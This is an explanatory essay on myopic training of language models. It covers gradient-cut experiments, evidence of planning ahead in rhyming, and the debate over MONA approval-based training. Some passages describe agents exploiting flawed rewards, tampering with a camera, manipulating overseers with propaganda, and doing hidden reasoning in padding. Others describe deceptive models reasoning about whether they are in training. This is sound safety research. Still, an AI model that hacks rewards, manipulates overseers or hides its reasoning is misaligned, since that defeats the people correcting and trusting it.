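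Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the loss adds up the errors of these predictions. Nearly all language models are transformers, a kind of network that stores the results of its computation at each position, called hidden states, to be used at later positions. The gradient of a later error therefore flows back into the earlier computation, so training is not entirely short-sighted even though each prediction covers only the next token.

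Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the two effects. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, and θᵢ for the weights as used at position i, although in a real model all positions share the same weights. The full gradient is

Σᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ₎﹥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

where the double sum runs over positions j later than i. The first sum improves each prediction for its own sake. The second trains the computation at position i to help with later predictions.

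Suppose the network at the first position can spend a share a of its capacity on something useful only at the second position, and the losses at the two positions are a² and (1 − a)², respectively. The full gradient leads to a = 0.5 and a total loss of 0.5. Without the second sum, a goes to 0, which reduces the first loss to 0 but raises the total loss to 1.

Pretraining does ignore the influence of the model's predictions on later text. The model reads tokens from existing text, not its own predictions, so no gradient rewards a prediction for making later tokens easier to predict. Reinforcement learning on whole responses changes this, because the model then reads its own output and every token gets credit for the final reward. Cutting the gradient through the hidden states would leave that credit in place, so a designer who wants myopia between tokens has to check both the hidden states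 and the output tokens.

### What happens when the gradient is cut

Wu and colleagues remove the second sum by putting a stop-gradient on the hidden states that each position receives from earlier positions. The later position still receives all the information in those states, and training still adjusts how it uses that information, but the gradient from its errors no longer flows back through the computation that produced them.

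This is another semi-gradient update with a two-argument loss. The first argument is the weights that process the past, and the second is the weights that make the current prediction. Training follows the gradient with respect to the second only, although both arguments always hold the same weights. When training stops changing the weights, they are the best ones for the current prediction, given a past processed with those same weights. Wu and colleagues prove that training converges if the loss is strongly convex and depends more on the present computation than on the past. The loss of a transformer, like that of other neural networks, isn't strongly convex.

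The myopia gap is the difference in loss between models trained with and without the cut. It measures how much the ordinary model gains by preparing for later tokens, which is called "pre-caching". The alternative explanation for forward-looking hidden states is "breadcrumbs", features that the model computes for the present prediction and that also turn out to be useful later. A model trained with the cut still learns breadcrumbs.

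Wu and colleagues first built a task that demands pre-caching. At each position the model reads a random number x. Usually it just has to output x, but with probability p it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, whereas computing one at each position and adding them up later is easy. At p = 0.01, there is a 90 percent chance that a given sine will never be needed. The ordinary model computed them all the same:

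| Loss | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Model with the cut | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, so the cut left little or no ability to do the task.

Natural text gave a very different result. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on short passages. The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with the cut. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the model with the cut kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context. It predicted slightly better than the normally trained model at the start of a passage and worse after that, as in the two-position example. So breadcrumbs explain most of what looks like preparation in GPT-2.

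Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that larger models lost more, with the gap widening from 70 million parameters upward. But all these models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so part of the gap could come from unlearning habits that a larger model had developed further, rather than from never having them. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

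The result most directly relevant to safety is in Wu and colleagues' appendix on multiplication. They padded the numbers with extra zeros, which add no information but give the network more positions to compute at. On pairs of five-digit numbers, padding raised the ordinary model's accuracy to 99 percent but lowered the accuracy of the model trained with the cut from 39 to 5 percent. The ordinary model apparently used the padding for hidden work, and the model trained with the cut did not. If this held in large models, the cut would make it harder for them to do hidden reasoning while writing filler text. Nobody has shown that, and in this experiment the cut also made the model bad at multiplication.

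### Planning in current language models

Researchers have since looked for plans inside far larger models without retraining them. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's computation before it writes a token contains about the tokens after it. This information faded within a few tokens in a made-up grammar but stayed comparatively high, even for models trained only to predict the next token, in a path-finding task where a good first move depends on the destination. How far a model looks ahead seems to depend on what the task requires, which fits the sine experiment.

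Rhyming couplets have become the standard test of planning in natural text, because a writer who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word will often get stuck. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents candidate rhyme words before it starts the second line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar circuits and tests 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It divides planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents a goal word early, which affects whether it later writes that word. In backward planning, the goal word also affects the words leading up to it, as when a model planning to write "elephant" first writes "an" instead of "a". Adding a suitable vector to the hidden states, called steering, altered both stages across the models.

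*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) makes a weaker claim about the second stage. At the end of the first line, its experiments amplified features for a different rhyme sound, and the larger Qwen-3 models (8 to 14 billion parameters) switched to the new rhyme. Some words before the rhyme also changed, but not in a way that showed strong backward planning. Even the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly only about 60 percent of the time without this intervention, so weak planning isn't surprising.

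Model size matters here too. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme from hidden states. At each layer, it compared the accuracy of probes at the line break and at the first word of the new line. In the Gemma-3 family, the line break's largest advantage at any layer was 0.11 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.38 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The steering results are stronger evidence, because a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

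These experiments don't prove that pre-caching now dominates, because none of them trained a model with the gradient cut. A rhyme word might be useful for predicting the very next word, since a line that ends in "rabbit" probably starts differently from one that ends in "light". The rhyme word could then be a breadcrumb, and a model trained with the cut might plan its rhymes as well. Testing this would require training two models of this size, one with the cut and one without, and repeating the steering on both. The evidence does rule out the assumption that a model can't look ahead because its training loss scores one token at a time.

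### The dispute over myopic training

Richard Ngo, whom *MONA* cites as a critic, questioned the value of myopic optimization in 2020. The simplest objection is that approval is harder to give than ordinary reward. If an agent sends an email, ordinary reinforcement learning can wait for the reply and reward the agent then, but an overseer giving approval has to judge the email right away. Defenders replied that an overseer could watch the whole episode and then approve or disapprove of each action. The critics answered that if the agent's actions together manipulate the overseer, the overseer will approve all of them, just as under ordinary training. The frozen-copy experiment supports the critics on this point, because approval that depended on outcomes, though easier to give, let the hack return.

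The coding experiment complicates the objection that limiting lookahead hurts performance, since the MONA agent wrote better programs than the agent trained with ordinary RL. But it did better because the other agent learned to exploit a flawed reward. MONA would probably hurt performance on a task with a sound reward and long-delayed results, and the experiments don't include such a task.

Another objection is mathematical. Any approval function M(s, a) is the optimal value function of an ordinary agent with the reward

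r = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

The subtracted term cancels the future value that ordinary training adds, so both kinds of training favour the same actions. The equation is correct, and it doesn't conflict with the experiments, in which both agents received the same feedback without the subtraction. But myopic training still makes a practical difference, because the cancellation works only if later steps earn what M predicts. The agent might find a way to earn more at a later step, by tampering or by exploiting a mistake. Unlike MONA, ordinary training would then credit the surplus to the earlier steps that set it up.

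Critics also doubted that an agent would stumble on tampering. They expected an agent to tamper only if it already wanted to, and by then a short training horizon would come too late. In Camera Dropbox, ordinary agents did stumble on tampering while exploring. But pushing a box in front of a camera is much easier than breaking into training code, so the critics may still be right about the kind of tampering they had in mind.

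The main counterargument is that people make less dangerous mistakes when they judge actions than when they specify a goal. A reward for collecting berries could favour seizing power to collect more of them, but an overseer who saw the agent trying to seize power would disapprove. The coding result fits this argument well, because the obvious flaw in the test score did no visible harm until ordinary training connected it to a later reward. The argument is weaker if the overseer doesn't understand the action. Xu and Hubinger's *Open Problems in Myopia* adapts an example from Ngo in which an agent plans a novel full of propaganda for AI. The overseer has to read the novel to judge how it will do, but may be persuaded by the propaganda.

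Both sides agreed that myopic training need not produce a myopic model. Farquhar and colleagues also accept this, and warn that a model with its own character might pursue hacks that its training never rewarded. MONA may add to the problem because it teaches models to take steps that serve distant goals, and Carlsmith expects such training to encourage goals that extend beyond the episode.

Xu and Hubinger argue that even an agent that cares only about its present reward might act as if it cared about the future. One example is the button that adds 1 to the present reward and subtracts 10 from the reward in the next episode. If the agent believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does, pressing means that the predecessor pressed too, so the agent gets 1 − 10 = −9, compared with 0 if it refrains. Uncertainty about which episode it is in can have the same effect. If pressing instead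 subtracts 10 from the reward of every agent after episode 1,000, the agent should refrain when it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that it is one of those later agents.

Doubt about who receives the reward has a similar effect. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get −1 each, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. If a coin flip decides whether the players' actions are swapped, each player's expected reward is 0.5 when their choices differ. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, even for a player who is completely selfish and short-sighted.

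A deceptive model could reason in the same way about whether it is in training or in use. Xu and Hubinger therefore suggest looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent always defects against its copies and never wonders which episode it is in. They note that causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, comes close. But an agent using it would often do better by rewriting itself to use a different theory.

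No experiment on MONA or on gradient cuts has tested these arguments, and a 2024 model with two-step tasks would have been a poor subject. The test is easy to run with a current model. A reviewer can offer it the second version of the button and vary the stated chance that it is in a late episode. If the model presses at 5 percent and refrains at 20 percent, it is behaving as the calculation predicts, and shortening its training horizon won't by itself change that.
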